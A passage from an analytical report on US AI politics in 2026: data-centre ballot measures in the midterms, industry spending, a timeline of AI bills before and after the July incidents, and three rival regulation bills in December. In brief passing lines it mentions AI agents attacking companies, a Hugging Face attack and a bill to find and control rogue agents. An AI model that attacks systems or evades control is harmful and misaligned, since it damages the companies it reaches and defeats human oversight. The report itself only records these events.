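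The towns were not a random sample of the country, because more than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives, which people are most likely to organise where a project has already annoyed them. The measures concerned power demand, the size of buildings and residents' say in planning. In Ohio, where voters approved 21 of them, Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University told FOX 2 Detroit (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026) that worries about electricity bills were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas. The results cannot show how many voters thought AI might kill everyone and how many wanted a smaller electricity bill, since both groups would support a cap on data centres.

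Jobs also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but it does not list extinction as a campaign issue.

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. This does not show that they lost because of AI, since boosters may have been just as common among Republicans who won. If 80 per cent of the Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had made no difference. Newsweek also found that the two parties held similar average views on AI safety and differed mainly over data centres, so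 an agreement on safety may be easier to reach than the campaign suggests.

The industry's money did not prevent these results. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million from AI interests and lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, although he had many reasons besides AI to want a Republican Congress. Donors often give most to candidates in trouble, so the defeats do not prove that the money was useless. Money may also matter more in committees, which few voters follow, but the election results provide no evidence either way.

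### Before and after July

Some supporters of regulation think the incidents of July 2026 achieved what years of argument had not. The dates of the main proposals support only part of this:

| Proposal | First made public | Relation to the July disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025 | Ten months earlier |
| FRONTIER Act | 4 June 2026, as a draft | Six weeks earlier |
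| Warner's testing bill | 21 July | Same day as OpenAI's announcement |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Two days after OpenAI's announcement |
| Sanders–Casar ban | 3 September, as a plan | Six weeks after OpenAI's announcement |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack |

The incidents did not prompt the two oldest proposals. Staff probably started work on the bills of 21 and 23 July before OpenAI's announcement too, since technical legislation usually takes more than two days to write. The incidents most clearly inspired the Stop Rogue AI Act, which asks a federal agency to develop ways to find and control AI agents. They may also have affected the terms of older bills. By November, for example, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports.

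Congress was also away for most of August, and the employees and Amodei issued their warnings almost as soon as it returned. Solender reports that these "doomsday warnings" revived existing bills. An incident and an argument were therefore both influencing Congress in September, and nobody can tell what effect either would have had alone. Evidence that agents had already attacked companies must have made the employees easier to believe.

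The strongest evidence against the claim is the comparison with 2023. There were no such incidents that year, only testimony, open letters and perhaps a film, yet Biden ordered companies to report their safety tests within six months of Altman's testimony. In 2026 there were several well-documented attacks, and Trump's main response was a voluntary accord. The change of president explains this contrast better than the shift from arguments to incidents. Trump's administration was stricter in practice than his posts suggest, but it began talks with the companies and imposed export controls on Anthropic's models before July.

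Other concerns seem to have moved Congress more than the danger of catastrophe did. On 9 November, six days after the elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits for energy and other projects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would also protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres. The AI measures with the best chance of becoming law by the end of the year were controls on selling advanced chips to China. Both Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding them to the annual defence bill after a spy scandal involving Nvidia and one of its customers. Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development because of rivalry with China, which was also a reason to restrict what Nvidia could sell.

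### The position in December

In early December supporters of regulation had three detailed bills to choose from, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not joined, would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast they increase their models' abilities. It was the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

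The arguments for these bills were still mostly informal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Unlike the odds in Russian roulette, the risk from superintelligence cannot be calculated by counting chambers. A new group called Irreplaceable modelled its campaign to halt frontier AI on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. AP also reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that Congress had no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

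The White House continued with its own approach and gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In Congress, bills that have not passed will lapse when the new members take office on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, companies would not have to follow them until around the end of 2028.
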